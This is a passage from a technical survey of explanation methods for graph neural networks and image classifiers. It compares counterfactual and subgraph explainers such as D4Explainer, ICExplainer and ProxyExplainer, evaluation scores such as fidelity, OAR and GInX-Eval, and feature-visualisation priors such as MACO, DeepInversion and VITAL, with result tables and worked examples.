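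Ground-truth faithfulness has the opposite weakness. On Tree-Grids, DiGNNExplainer's graphs contain 89% of the motifs, but the network's average probability for them is 0.507, which is almost no evidence that it recognises the classes in them. Under the usual definition of a subgraph, which allows extra edges, a large enough complete graph with the right node types would contain every motif. Using both measures rules out graphs that fail either test, but it can't rule out a graph that contains a familiar motif when something else produces the confident prediction.

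The term "ground truth" is also too strong. Das and Heindorf take it, along with "predictive faithfulness", from *OpenXAI* (2022). There, the ground truth is the coefficients of the explained model itself, and predictive faithfulness measures how much the prediction changes when one perturbs the features that an explanation marks as important. A community in the citation data is instead a property of the data, and the network may not use it. *BAGEL* (2022) raises this concern about ground-truth explanations for graphs in general. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) gives an example in which the planted motif is a house, but a square or a triangle alone leads to the correct prediction nearly as often. An explanation showing just the triangle could describe the network accurately and still score lower for omitting the rest of the house.

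Saha and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, propose coverage, a measure tied more closely to the explained network. It is the share of the graphs assigned to a class that have embeddings within a radius $r$ of at least one explanation's embedding. They set $r = 1/(2L)$, where $L$ is the maximum rate at which the class probability can change with the embedding, so a covered graph and its nearest explanation differ in class probability by at most one half. In practice they use an angular version of this distance. On MUTAG, ten mutagen explanations from GNNInterpreter had an average class probability of 0.987 but covered only 41% of the class, compared with 77% for XGNN. Saha and Bandyopadhyay did not test GIN-Graph or either diffusion method.

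Coverage can also reveal when a generator keeps producing one pattern. Saha and Bandyopadhyay built classes in which each graph contains one of two shapes. Explanations showing only one shape got about the same class score as explanations showing both, but covered far fewer graphs. In another experiment, random graphs got a higher score for one class than the class's own shape did, but their coverage was low. Further tests indicated that the network chose this class whenever a graph lacked convincing evidence for the other three. A generator trained on this class would keep producing the class's shape, even though the network apparently relied on the lack of evidence for the other classes.

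## Counterfactuals and subgraphs for a single graph

Unlike a class-level generator, which has to build a plausible graph from nothing, a method that explains a single prediction starts from a real graph. But most such methods delete parts of that graph, and what remains can still be quite unlike the training data.

### What deletion does to a graph

Mutag's molecules average about 30 atoms and 31 bonds, while an NO₂ group, often the right explanation for a mutagen, has only three atoms and two bonds. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a network trained on whole molecules may misclassify such a fragment on its own, even if the network relies on exactly that fragment when it classifies a whole molecule.

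Deleting a single edge can take a graph outside the training distribution. A connected graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges has $m - n + 1$ independent cycles, which is one or two for an average Mutag molecule. If each ring has six bonds, rings account for about nine of the molecule's 31 bonds, and deleting any other bond splits it in two. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation*, give an example with a network that detects cliques, groups of nodes all joined to one another. They applied occlusion, which scores an edge by how much the prediction changes without it. The top-scoring edge was not in a clique, but removing it disconnected the graph, and the network had trained only on connected graphs.

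The prediction may therefore have changed because the deletion removed evidence, or because it produced a graph so strange that the network's output means little. Chen and colleagues, who developed D4Explainer, illustrate the second cause with the Tree-Cycle data. An earlier method, CF-GNNExplainer, takes a node that the network labels "tree" and deletes nearby edges until the label becomes "cycle". But deleting edges can't create a cycle, because any cycle left afterwards was already there. The result is accurate in that the network does output "cycle" for the edited graph, but it doesn't show how the network recognises cycles in real graphs.

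A network can also misclassify a subgraph that contains real evidence because the subgraph is unlike the graphs it was trained on. In *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023), the embeddings of toxic fragments from MUTAG lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and the network classified the fragments as non-toxic. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also found that a GNN's accuracy dropped significantly on graphs containing only the explanation edges. On MUTAG, accuracy stayed high when the explanation edges had small weights and all the others had large ones, so part of that network's evidence may lie outside the annotated explanation.

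### Counterfactuals that can add edges

D4Explainer's counterfactual mode can add edges as well as delete them. The program randomly flips edges in the original graph, as in any discrete graph diffusion, and gives the damaged graph and the original node features to the denoiser. It trains the denoiser with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - p_{\hat y}(\tilde G)\big)\big]$$

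where $\tilde G$ is the denoiser's output and $p_{\hat y}$ is the explained network's probability for its original prediction. The first term is the cross-entropy for recovering the original edges. Since $\alpha$ multiplies the evidence term, the prior weight $\lambda$ is $1/\alpha$.

For one graph, the counterfactual loss is 4.6 when the original class has a probability of 0.99, 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 at 0.1. Once the prediction has flipped, the loss can fall only slightly further, and the reconstruction term favours restoring any edges that made no difference to the prediction.

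Allowing additions as well as deletions makes the search much larger. A molecule with 30 atoms and 31 bonds has 435 pairs of atoms. There are 4,495 ways to delete three bonds, but about 13.6 million ways to choose three pairs and add or delete a bond at each. A trained denoiser avoids checking them one by one.

The reconstruction term mainly rewards closeness to the original graph, but a graph can be close to the original and still be implausible. For example, giving a fluorine atom a second bond is a single edit, but it makes the molecule impossible. The denoiser was trained on many fluorine atoms with one bond, so it should rarely produce this edit, though no constraint prevents it. D4Explainer also leaves atom types unchanged, so it can't explain a prediction by replacing one atom with another.

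Chen and colleagues measured how often the prediction changed as they raised the permitted share of changed edges from 0 to 30%. The table gives the area under the resulting curve.

| Dataset | D4Explainer | CF-GNNExplainer |
|---|---:|---:|
| BA-Shapes | 0.838 | 0.773 |
| Tree-Cycle | 0.917 | 0.812 |
| Tree-Grids | 0.905 | 0.537 |
| Cornell (web pages) | 0.623 | 0.328 |
| BA-3Motif | 0.912 | 0.302 |
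| Mutag | 0.765 | 0.797 |
| BBBP (molecules) | 0.781 | 0.623 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 0.737 | 0.715 |

The biggest gain is on BA-3Motif, where turning a cycle into a house or a grid requires adding edges. The ability to add edges doesn't help on Mutag, possibly because deleting bonds is enough to break up an NO₂ group.

The D4Explainer paper also compares the counterfactuals with real test graphs by adding up the MMDs for three statistics: node degrees, clustering (how often a node's neighbours are connected to each other) and the graph's spectrum (the eigenvalues of a matrix describing its connections). D4Explainer had the lowest total on BBBP, 0.0861 against 0.1109 for the next best method, and on NCI1, 0.1359 against 0.1629. On Mutag, its total of 0.1416 was slightly worse than the 0.1384 of SAExplainer, a gradient-based method.

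However, SAExplainer's counterfactual accuracy on Mutag was only 0.300. A method that returned every graph unchanged would get an excellent MMD but an accuracy of zero, so the two measures need to be interpreted together. On Mutag, D4Explainer has slightly lower accuracy and slightly lower MMD than CF-GNNExplainer, and the improvement in MMD comes entirely from the spectrum. None of the three statistics includes atom types, so they can't be used to determine whether a molecule is chemically possible.

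### A stronger reminder of the original graph

In *Generating In-Distribution Counterfactual Explanation for Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) argue that D4Explainer doesn't always capture the variety of real graphs. Their method, ICExplainer, adds an encoder that maps the undamaged graph to a Gaussian distribution over latent vectors. It samples $Z$ from this distribution and gives it to the denoiser along with the damaged graph. An additional loss trains the encoder so that $Z$ contains enough information to reconstruct the graph, while keeping its distribution close to a standard Gaussian.

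The ICExplainer paper describes $Z$ as capturing the true distribution of the input graphs and uses it as a prior for the reverse diffusion. But each $Z$ comes from the graph being explained, so it is largely a compressed copy of that graph. This matters most at high noise levels, where the damaged edges contain almost no information about the original. D4Explainer's denoiser then has little besides the node features to work from, while ICExplainer's still has $Z$. ICExplainer should therefore make fewer unnecessary changes, and it does. In the table, validity is the share of counterfactuals that change the prediction.

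| Dataset | Validity, D4Explainer | Validity, ICExplainer | Edges changed, D4Explainer | Edges changed, ICExplainer | Total MMD, D4Explainer | Total MMD, ICExplainer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree-Circles | 0.905 | 0.975 | 10.7% | 6.7% | 0.1400 | 0.0844 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.883 | 0.935 | 27.3% | 8.1% | 0.2183 | 0.1612 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.789 | 0.937 | 20.0% | 10.7% | 0.1011 | 0.0812 |
| MUTAG | 0.684 | 0.843 | 10.4% | 4.9% | 0.2314 | 0.1629 |

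The evidence for plausibility is weakest on MUTAG. ICExplainer's total MMD narrowly beats the 0.1682 of ProxyExplainer, a subgraph method adapted for counterfactuals, and no spread across runs is reported for this measure. Among the six methods, ICExplainer ranked third on degree distance and fourth on spectral distance. The total also depends heavily on whichever statistic varies most. PGExplainer, which trains a small network to score edges, had by far the best degree distance on MUTAG but the worst total, because of its spectral distance.

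ICExplainer worked best with a weight of 0.005 to 0.1 on the prediction loss, or a prior weight of 10 to 200. On BA-2motifs, raising the prediction-loss weight did not always improve performance. Chen, He and colleagues suggest that large weights lead to aggressive changes that push the graphs away from the data.

Other recent methods train a diffusion model that takes the class as an input. *Graph Diffusion Counterfactual Explanation* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2025) steers such a model with classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between the model's outputs with and without the target class. The method can also target a value of a continuous property.

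*Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) keeps the counterfactual close to the original by reusing random numbers. An edge can be drawn by adding random noise to the log probabilities of "present" and "absent" and picking the larger. The method damages the graph, then finds noise values that would make the denoiser undo the damage step by step under the original label. It then reuses those values with the target label. If changing the label lowers an edge's probability from 0.9 to 0.8, two independent draws would differ 26% of the time, but draws with the same noise would differ only 10% of the time. The method tries different amounts of damage to find a minimal counterfactual, and returns none if every attempt fails.

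*Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) also changes node features, which D4Explainer and ICExplainer leave alone.

### Counterfactuals for a whole class

Thousands of separate counterfactuals give little sense of how a network behaves in general. In *GCFX*, Hu and Liu (2026) therefore look for a small set that covers as much of a class as possible. A counterfactual covers a graph if the edit distance between them, which measures how much editing it takes to turn one into the other, is below a threshold.

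GCFX first generates candidate counterfactuals with an autoencoder. Two encoders receive the graph, one with its own label and the other with the opposite label. The program replaces each node's vector with the nearest of 1,024 stored vectors, and a decoder builds a graph from the result. The stored vectors are the plausibility prior, because they limit the decoder to a finite set of local patterns. But the program learns them while both reconstructing real graphs and generating counterfactuals, so the patterns don't come from the data alone. A greedy algorithm then repeatedly adds the candidate that covers the most new graphs, up to 50 for each real dataset.

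On Mutag, the GCFX set covered 59.8% of the target class, compared with 53.3% for GCFExplainer, which finds candidates through random edits. On BBBP, GCFX's lead was only about one percentage point. The average distance from a graph to its nearest counterfactual was higher for GCFX than for GCFExplainer on all three molecular datasets (0.19 against 0.15 on Mutag), though Hu and Liu describe it as low.

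Hu and Liu's strongest claim for GCFX is that the molecules it generates are chemically possible. In the illustrated examples, GCFExplainer produced a fluorine atom with four bonds and a carbon atom with six, while GCFX's molecules obeyed valency rules. A few pictures are weak evidence when a program could have checked every molecule, but Hu and Liu don't report how many generated molecules passed a valency check, or any MMD.

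### Explaining with unaltered graphs

CoGE, a method by Faber and colleagues, compares the given graph with real graphs instead of altered ones. It uses ten similar graphs with the same label and ten with a different label. The comparison relies on optimal transport, which moves weight from the nodes of one graph to those of another in the way that minimizes the total of weight times distance between node embeddings.

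Each node of the given graph starts with equal weight, and the program adjusts the weights $w$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{different}}(w) - L_{\text{same}}(w) + L_{\text{self}}(w)$$

The first term is the average transport cost to the graphs with a different label, and the second is the average transport cost to the graphs with the same label. The third is the cost of moving from $w$ back to equal weights. The nodes that end up with low weights are the explanation.

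A two-node example shows why. One node is ordinary and has embedding 0, the other is distinctive and has embedding 1, and $w$ is the weight on the distinctive node. If both nodes of the differently labelled graph have embedding 0, the first cost is $w$. If the graph with the same label is identical to the given one, the other two costs are both $|w - 0.5|$ and cancel out. The objective is then $w$, so minimizing it moves all the weight off the distinctive node.

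Faber and colleagues tested CoGE on random trees with cycles or cliques attached and counted how many of the attached edges it ranked highest. CoGE found 78% of the cycle edges and 99% of the clique edges. GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over the edges, found 43% and 73%, and random guessing found 41% and 58%. CoGE was less accurate when it compared average embeddings instead of using optimal transport.

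CoGE never runs the network on an unfamiliar graph, but as a result it doesn't test the prediction directly. It finds nodes with distinctive embeddings, but the final layers of the network may not use what makes them distinctive. After five rounds of message passing, a node's embedding also reflects its surroundings, so CoGE may mark a node as important because of evidence several edges away.

### Filling in the rest of the graph

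Chen, Zhang and colleagues do run the network, but on a completed graph. Many subgraph methods look for a small fragment $G_s$ that carries a lot of information about the label, and estimate this information by giving the fragment to the network. ProxyExplainer instead averages the network's output $f$ over proxy graphs, which contain the fragment and a plausible remainder:

$$P(Y \mid G_s) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\tilde G \sim Q(\tilde G \mid G_s)}\big[f(\tilde G)\big]$$

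An explainer network assigns every edge a probability of belonging to the fragment. One autoencoder reconstructs the fragment, while a variational autoencoder produces a random variation on the remaining edges. The program adds the two adjacency matrices to form a proxy graph and runs the explained network on it. It trains the autoencoders to keep the proxy close to the original graph, and trains the explainer to find a small fragment whose proxies still get the right label.

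The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random annotated edge above a random unannotated one. It also shows how far the annotated fragment and the proxy are from the original graph in embedding space.

| Dataset | AUC, best other method | AUC, ProxyExplainer | Distance, fragment | Distance, proxy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mutag | 0.863 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.368 |
| Benzene | 0.793 | 0.845 | 1.010 | 0.767 |
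| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.811 | 0.934 | 0.940 | 0.719 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.706 | 0.758 | 0.806 | 0.779 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.906 | 0.935 | 1.210 | 0.583 |
| BA-3motifs | 0.859 | 0.960 | 1.199 | 0.613 |

On Fluoride-Carbonyl, the proxies were hardly closer to the data than the fragments were, and the gain in AUC was smaller than the variation between runs. On the other datasets, the proxies were clearly closer. On Mutag, the total MMDs were 1.032 for the annotated fragments, 0.813 for PGExplainer's explanations and 0.317 for the proxies. The correct fragments were thus further from the data than the explanations of a less accurate method, so a prior that required the fragment itself to look like a molecule would favour the wrong explanation.

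ProxyExplainer assumes that the remainder contains no important evidence, which may be false while the explainer is still learning. If the fragment omits an NO₂ group, that group is in the remainder, which the variational autoencoder has learned to reproduce. The proxy may then contain NO₂ and get the label "mutagen", so the explainer is rewarded for a fragment that lacks the evidence. The random variation must disrupt omitted evidence often enough to prevent this. The AUCs suggest that it usually does on these datasets, but a better generator could make the problem worse.

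MixupExplainer, an earlier method, fills in the remainder from another graph. This avoids copying the omitted evidence but assumes that any fragment can go with any background. In 2026, Chen, Salehi, Schafir and colleagues developed the proxy approach further in *Addressing Structural Distribution Shift in Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* by combining parametric and non-parametric optimisation. They also formally define an explanation as a subgraph sufficient to preserve the prediction and as compact as possible, and conclude that such subgraphs differ fundamentally from whole graphs. This makes sense because real graphs contain plenty that the prediction doesn't need, which a minimal explanation leaves out.

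### Scores that depend on deletion

Researchers often judge a subgraph with two fidelity scores:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = p_c(G) - p_c(G \setminus G_s), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = p_c(G) - p_c(G_s)$$

A good explanation should have a high $\mathrm{Fid}_+$, because removing it hurts the prediction, and a low $\mathrm{Fid}_-$, because it preserves the prediction by itself. But both scores require the network to classify a cut-up graph, so they have the same problem as the explanations they evaluate.

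Amara and colleagues tested a deliberately bad explainer that reverses the annotations, giving the highest importance to the edges that matter least. On a dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs, this explainer had by far the best score on a measure based on $\mathrm{Fid}_-$. On BA-2Motifs, random explanations came first.

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proposes scores that delete only some of the edges at a time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used these scores to test ProxyExplainer. On Mutag, its advantage almost disappeared, with a $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ of 0.040 against MixupExplainer's 0.037 and a $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ of 0.145 against 0.146. Its large lead in AUC is therefore much stronger evidence that it agrees better with chemists' annotations than that it describes the network better.

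Another approach is to complete the fragment with a generator before scoring it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, object that the generator can add structure that itself supports the prediction. They say that in the mutagenicity data, molecules with a harmless chlorine atom always have a mutagenic NH₂ group too. A generator that completes a carbon–chlorine fragment will therefore tend to add NH₂, and the prediction is then attributed to the chlorine.

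OAR scores an explanation by keeping it fixed and randomly adding and deleting edges elsewhere in the graph. If the prediction barely changes on average, the explanation gets a good score. An autoencoder trained on the dataset reconstructs each altered graph, and graphs that it reconstructs badly get less weight in the average. For example, if two altered graphs have reconstruction losses of 2 and 8, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the class probability is 0.9 for the first graph and 0.1 for the second, the weighted average is 0.74, compared with an unweighted average of 0.5.

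Fang and colleagues ranked six explainers by each score and compared each ranking with the explainers' ranking by recall of annotated edges. The table gives the share of the 15 pairs of explainers that both rankings put in the same order. A random ranking would average about 0.5.

| Dataset | Deletion | Generation | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BA3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| TR3 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
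| MNIST superpixels | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Mutag | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

SimOAR is a simpler version of OAR that drops the autoencoder and changes only a small share of the edges. Fang and colleagues recommend it partly because OAR requires users to trust a second opaque network. SimOAR's good results suggest that most of the improvement comes from making only small changes.

OAR assumes that perturbing important evidence will change the prediction. This assumption fails for a default class such as nonmutagen, because most changes will leave the prediction unchanged and almost any explanation will score well. Large explanations also have an advantage because they leave less to perturb, so a fair comparison needs explanations of the same size. The score should measure what the network uses, so agreement with annotations is an imperfect test of it.

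GInX-Eval tries to make the cut-up graphs familiar to the network. For each explainer, Amara and colleagues delete the top-ranked 10% of edges from all the training and test graphs, fine-tune the network on the reduced training graphs, and measure its error rate on the reduced test graphs. They then repeat this with larger shares of edges. If the error rate rises, the deleted edges were informative. They adapted the idea from work on image attributions, where researchers have had much the same dispute.

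On graphs with planted houses or grids, the fine-tuning kept accuracy from falling when irrelevant edges were deleted, while deleting the planted shapes caused a sharp drop after the first 10%. Amara and colleagues also found that several popular explainers, including Grad-CAM and PGExplainer, removed edges that were less informative than those deleted at random.

But random deletion also did about as much damage as deleting the annotated edges on every annotated dataset except Benzene. Amara and colleagues suggest that informative edges are strongly correlated, so losing a few of them is enough to do the damage. Because the test often can't separate a correct explanation from a random one, it can expose very bad explainers but is of little use for assessing good ones.

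GInX-Eval also assumes that results from the fine-tuned network apply to the original. Suppose every mutagen had both an NO₂ group and an NH₂ group, and the original network used only NO₂. After NO₂ is deleted, the network could learn to use NH₂ instead during fine-tuning. Accuracy would hardly fall, so NO₂ would look uninformative even though the original network depended on it. The deletions can also reveal the label. If an explainer removes rings from mutagens and chains from other molecules, the fine-tuned network can learn to classify each molecule by what is missing.

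Recent work has continued to train new networks. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* trains a substitute that remains accurate on graphs containing only explanation edges. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses explanations to guide a GNN's training, then checks whether the GNN does better on unfamiliar data, such as molecules of a different weight. This test favors explanations that identify the real causes of a label, so an explanation that correctly showed the original network relying on a misleading background pattern would score poorly.

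## Image explanations constrained by statistics and network features

Whatever a photograph shows, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and broad patterns are stronger than fine ones. The first plausibility priors for images were short formulas that encouraged a few such regularities, so they did not require training a model of the data. Two later methods, DeepInversion and VITAL, instead compare generated images with real ones using the layers of the network being explained. Most methods in this section can explain either a class or a single neuron, which is one of the numbers in an inner layer.

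### What the early priors assume

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, use a steeper version of Simonyan and colleagues' penalty on large pixel values:

$$R_\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\lVert x_i\rVert}{B}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $x_i$ is the colour vector of pixel $i$, $N$ is the number of pixels, and $B$ is a typical length for such a vector. With their choice of $\alpha = 6$, the penalty for a pixel is 1/64 at half the typical length and 64 at twice the typical length. Like the original, this penalty doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged.

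Total variation penalises differences between neighbours:

$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{u,v}\Big[(x_{u,v+1}-x_{u,v})^2 + (x_{u+1,v}-x_{u,v})^2\Big]^{\beta/2}$$

The prior assumes that images consist of smooth patches. A jump from 0 to 1 between two pixels adds a penalty of 1 for any exponent $\beta$. If the same change takes four equal steps, the penalty is still 1 at $\beta = 1$ but only 0.25 at $\beta = 2$, so the larger exponent blurs edges. Exponents below 1 fit the edges in real photographs better, but Mahendran and Vedaldi saw isolated spikes even at $\beta = 1$ and chose 2. The prior does not constrain what the patches depict.

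Another option is to blur the image slightly at every step of the search:

$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \epsilon\,\nabla s_c(x_t)$$

where $r$ is the blur. Its effect is easiest to see through the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. A Gaussian blur with a width of one pixel keeps 98% of a wave 32 pixels long but less than 1% of a wave two pixels long. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, point out that blurring amounts to a squared penalty on each wave according to its frequency. It therefore discourages sharp edges along with noise.

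Random shifts work differently, because they make an assumption about the evidence rather than the pixels. The search maximises the average score over small displacements $\tau$:

$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[s_c(\text{shift}_\tau(x))\big]$$

Suppose a score responds linearly to stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next. Shifting the image by one pixel reverses the stripes, so the response averages to zero over the two positions. The same shift hardly affects an eye 30 pixels wide. Shifts thus remove patterns tied to the pixel grid, but they don't limit the colours or the number of eyes.

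Fourier parametrisation changes the variables of the search:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

The program adjusts $z$, and the fixed weights $w$ are smaller for finer waves. If a wave has a weight of 0.1, its gradient with respect to $z$ and the effect of each change in $z$ on the image are both a tenth as large, so the wave grows 100 times more slowly than one with a weight of 1. This builds in the assumption that fine waves are weak. But Olah and colleagues call the technique preconditioning and doubt that it counts as a regulariser, because it changes the path of the search but not the set of optima. Fine noise can still build up if the gradient consistently increases it.

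Researchers still use these techniques. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) searches over Fourier components, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies random transformations. The latter reports that the resulting images show exaggerated features of the target concepts but can be hard to interpret.

These images often repeat parts of an object. An image for "bell pepper" may contain pieces of several peppers and no whole one because, as Nguyen and colleagues observe in their survey, these priors match only local statistics. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) attribute the repetition to the gradient, since a single step can strengthen an existing ostrich head and start new ones elsewhere if both raise the score. They reduced the repetition by first smoothing heavily, which tends to leave one blurry object, and then updating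 the centre of the image more often than its edges.

They also grouped a class's training images into ten clusters and started each search from the average of 15 images near a cluster's centre. This gave separate images of red and green peppers. Some of the "grocery store" images looked like produce, and the network labelled two of them "custard apple" and "fig" ahead of "grocery store".

### Fixing the strength of every wave

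Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that Fourier parametrisation failed on newer networks. On a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and repeatedly combines information across them, it produced images with far more energy in fine waves than ImageNet photographs have. They hadn't seen this problem with older networks.

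Their method, MACO, makes the frequency prior a hard constraint. Every wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. MACO sets the magnitudes $r$ to their average over natural images and searches only over the phases $\varphi$:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{data}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x')|$$

Fel and colleagues chose to optimise phase because experiments show that people recognise objects mainly by it. MACO has no prior weight $\lambda$ to tune. Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the sum of squared pixels and, if opposite borders are joined, the total variation at $\beta = 2$. Two of the older priors penalise these quantities, which pushes them towards zero, whereas MACO holds them at a level set by real images.

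Very different images can have the same Fourier magnitudes. The four-pixel images $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ have identical magnitudes, although the first has all its energy in one pixel and the second spreads it evenly. Nor does an average spectrum determine whether an image contains one eye or ten. A regular grid of identical eyes would produce peaks in the spectrum, but eyes of different sizes at irregular positions need not. A 224×224 image has about 25,000 free phases per colour channel. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* therefore overstates the constraint when it says that MACO keeps images within the natural image distribution.

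Fel and colleagues compared 500 MACO images with 500 from the Fourier method for each of three networks. MACO's FIDs were 231, 242 and 313, only slightly better than the Fourier method's 250, 258 and 318. The difference was larger when six other classifiers labelled the images. They recognised between 48% and 97% of the MACO images, depending on the pair of networks, and between 20% and 64% of the Fourier images.

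Much of the improvement comes from random crops and added noise during the search. Removing them, along with a mask that hides barely changed regions, raised MACO's average logit on one transformer from 5.1 to 11.7 but worsened its FID from 211 to 325. The Fourier method without its random transformations had an FID of 313, so fixing the magnitudes alone did not improve FID.

The best evidence for MACO is a study with 174 participants. Each saw two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden and guessed which copy the network would score higher for a class. Seeing MACO's images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.0 with the mask and 2.5 without it, compared with seeing no visualisations. The Fourier images did not significantly improve the odds. MACO has done less well on inner features of a more recent network, DINOv3. Zhou and colleagues asked four people to rate MACO's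 images for 100 such features from 1 to 4, and the average was 1.92.

### Statistics already stored in the network

*Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepInversion, a method meant to recreate a network's training images when the data are unavailable. It uses statistics from batch normalisation, a step that rescales the activations in many convolutional networks. These networks apply each feature detector at every position, producing a map of activations called a channel. During training, the normalisation layers record a running mean and variance for every channel.

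DeepInversion raises the class probability while penalising pixel norm, total variation and the distance from the stored statistics:

$$R_{\text{feature}} = \sum_l \lVert \mu_l(\hat x) - \mu_l^{\text{stored}}\rVert + \sum_l \lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat x) - \sigma_l^{2,\text{stored}}\rVert$$

The program calculates $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ at layer $l$ over a batch of generated images. Constraining these statistics is an embedding prior like GNNInterpreter's cosine term, but it covers many layers and limits the size of the activations as well as their direction.

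Four other networks correctly labelled 80% to 94% of the images that DeepInversion made from a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, but 7% to 28% of those made without the feature term. Yin and colleagues also trained a new network on 140,000 generated images alone, and it reached 73.8% accuracy on real photographs, compared with 77.3% for the original. The images evidently contain much of what the network learned. They also tend to have similar colours and simplified backgrounds, which could reflect the network's features or merely the random noise that every search starts from.

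The stored statistics describe all classes together. A single image of a balloon must therefore activate a fur channel as much as the average ImageNet photograph does, whereas in a batch of 64, images of dogs can raise the batch's average to that level. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found in *VITAL* that DeepInversion's FID rose from 36 with batches of 64 to 124 with single images. Vision transformers usually have no batch normalisation, so the method doesn't work on them.

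A mean and a variance also capture little of the shape of a distribution. Suppose a beak detector has the activations 0, 1, 1 and 4 at four positions in a real photograph. The activations 0, 0, 3 and 3 have the same mean, 1.5, and the same variance, 2.25. DeepInversion therefore can't distinguish one strong response from two moderate ones, which might come from two beaks.

### Matching whole distributions

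VITAL, Görgün and colleagues' own method, compares all the activations in a channel with those of chosen reference images. It starts from noise and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \frac{1}{|z_l|}\sum_i \big(z_{l,i} - z^{r}_{l,i}\big)^2$$

where $z_l$ contains the generated image's activations at layer $l$. The targets $z^r_l$ are the reference activations, rearranged within each channel so that the largest value lines up with the generated image's largest, the second largest with its second largest, and so on. For ResNet-50, the sum covers five layers from the first to the last convolutional block.

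For example, suppose that a channel has activations 3, 0, 2 and 1 in the generated image and 1, 0, 4 and 1 in the reference:

| Position | Generated | Rearranged reference | Squared difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The loss is the average of the last column, which is 0.5. Gradient descent strengthens the response at position 1 and weakens the one at position 3, so a second beak would tend to fade. The activations 0, 0, 3 and 3, which satisfied DeepInversion, have a loss of 1.5 against this reference.

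With several references, the program sorts each one's activations and averages them rank by rank. For example, references with activations 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2, 2, 2, 2 give a target of 1, 1, 1, 5. Like GNNInterpreter's class mean, the target may not resemble any of the real examples used to compute it.

Sorting also discards position, so swapping the activations at two positions does not change the loss. Each channel has its own loss, and no term penalizes an eye detector and a nose detector for responding far apart. Deeper layers respond to larger regions, which restricts the arrangement to some extent.

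For a class, VITAL uses 50 random training images with that label as references. For an inner neuron, it cuts the training images into patches and keeps the 50 that activate the neuron most, with no more than one per image.

Those patches may share features that don't matter to the neuron. A neuron that detects beaks will often have grass in its top patches, and matching the activations would reproduce the grass. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance before matching. It calculates relevance using layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the neuron, dividing its activation among earlier features according to their contributions. If a grass channel has an activation of 3 and a relevance of 0, its target is 0. A beak channel with the same activation and a relevance of 0.5 has a target of 1.5.

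### VITAL against the earlier methods

Görgün and colleagues generated images from three random starts for every ImageNet class. Each cell below gives, in order, the percentage of images that the explained network labelled correctly, the FID, and the percentage labelled correctly by CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with captions. The FIDs use ResNet-50 features, so they aren't comparable with Fel and colleagues' figures. The last column shows CLIP's accuracy on photographs that the explained network had classified correctly.

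| Network | Fourier | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 21.3 / 422 / 6.7 | 29.4 / 361 / 12.9 | 100.0 / 36 / 29.9 | 99.9 / 59 / 66.6 | 69.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 15.5 / 410 / 4.9 | 9.2 / 419 / 9.3 | 100.0 / 93 / 10.0 | 99.9 / 79 / 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1 / 454 / 2.8 | 66.1 / 370 / 7.2 | – | 100.0 / 89 / 63.5 | 65.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3 / 448 / 1.7 | 44.3 / 372 / 3.9 | – | 99.8 / 128 / 68.2 | 64.8 |
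| ViT-L-32 | 17.0 / 332 / 10.3 | 24.9 / 281 / 17.5 | – | 89.6 / 174 / 56.0 | 65.8 |

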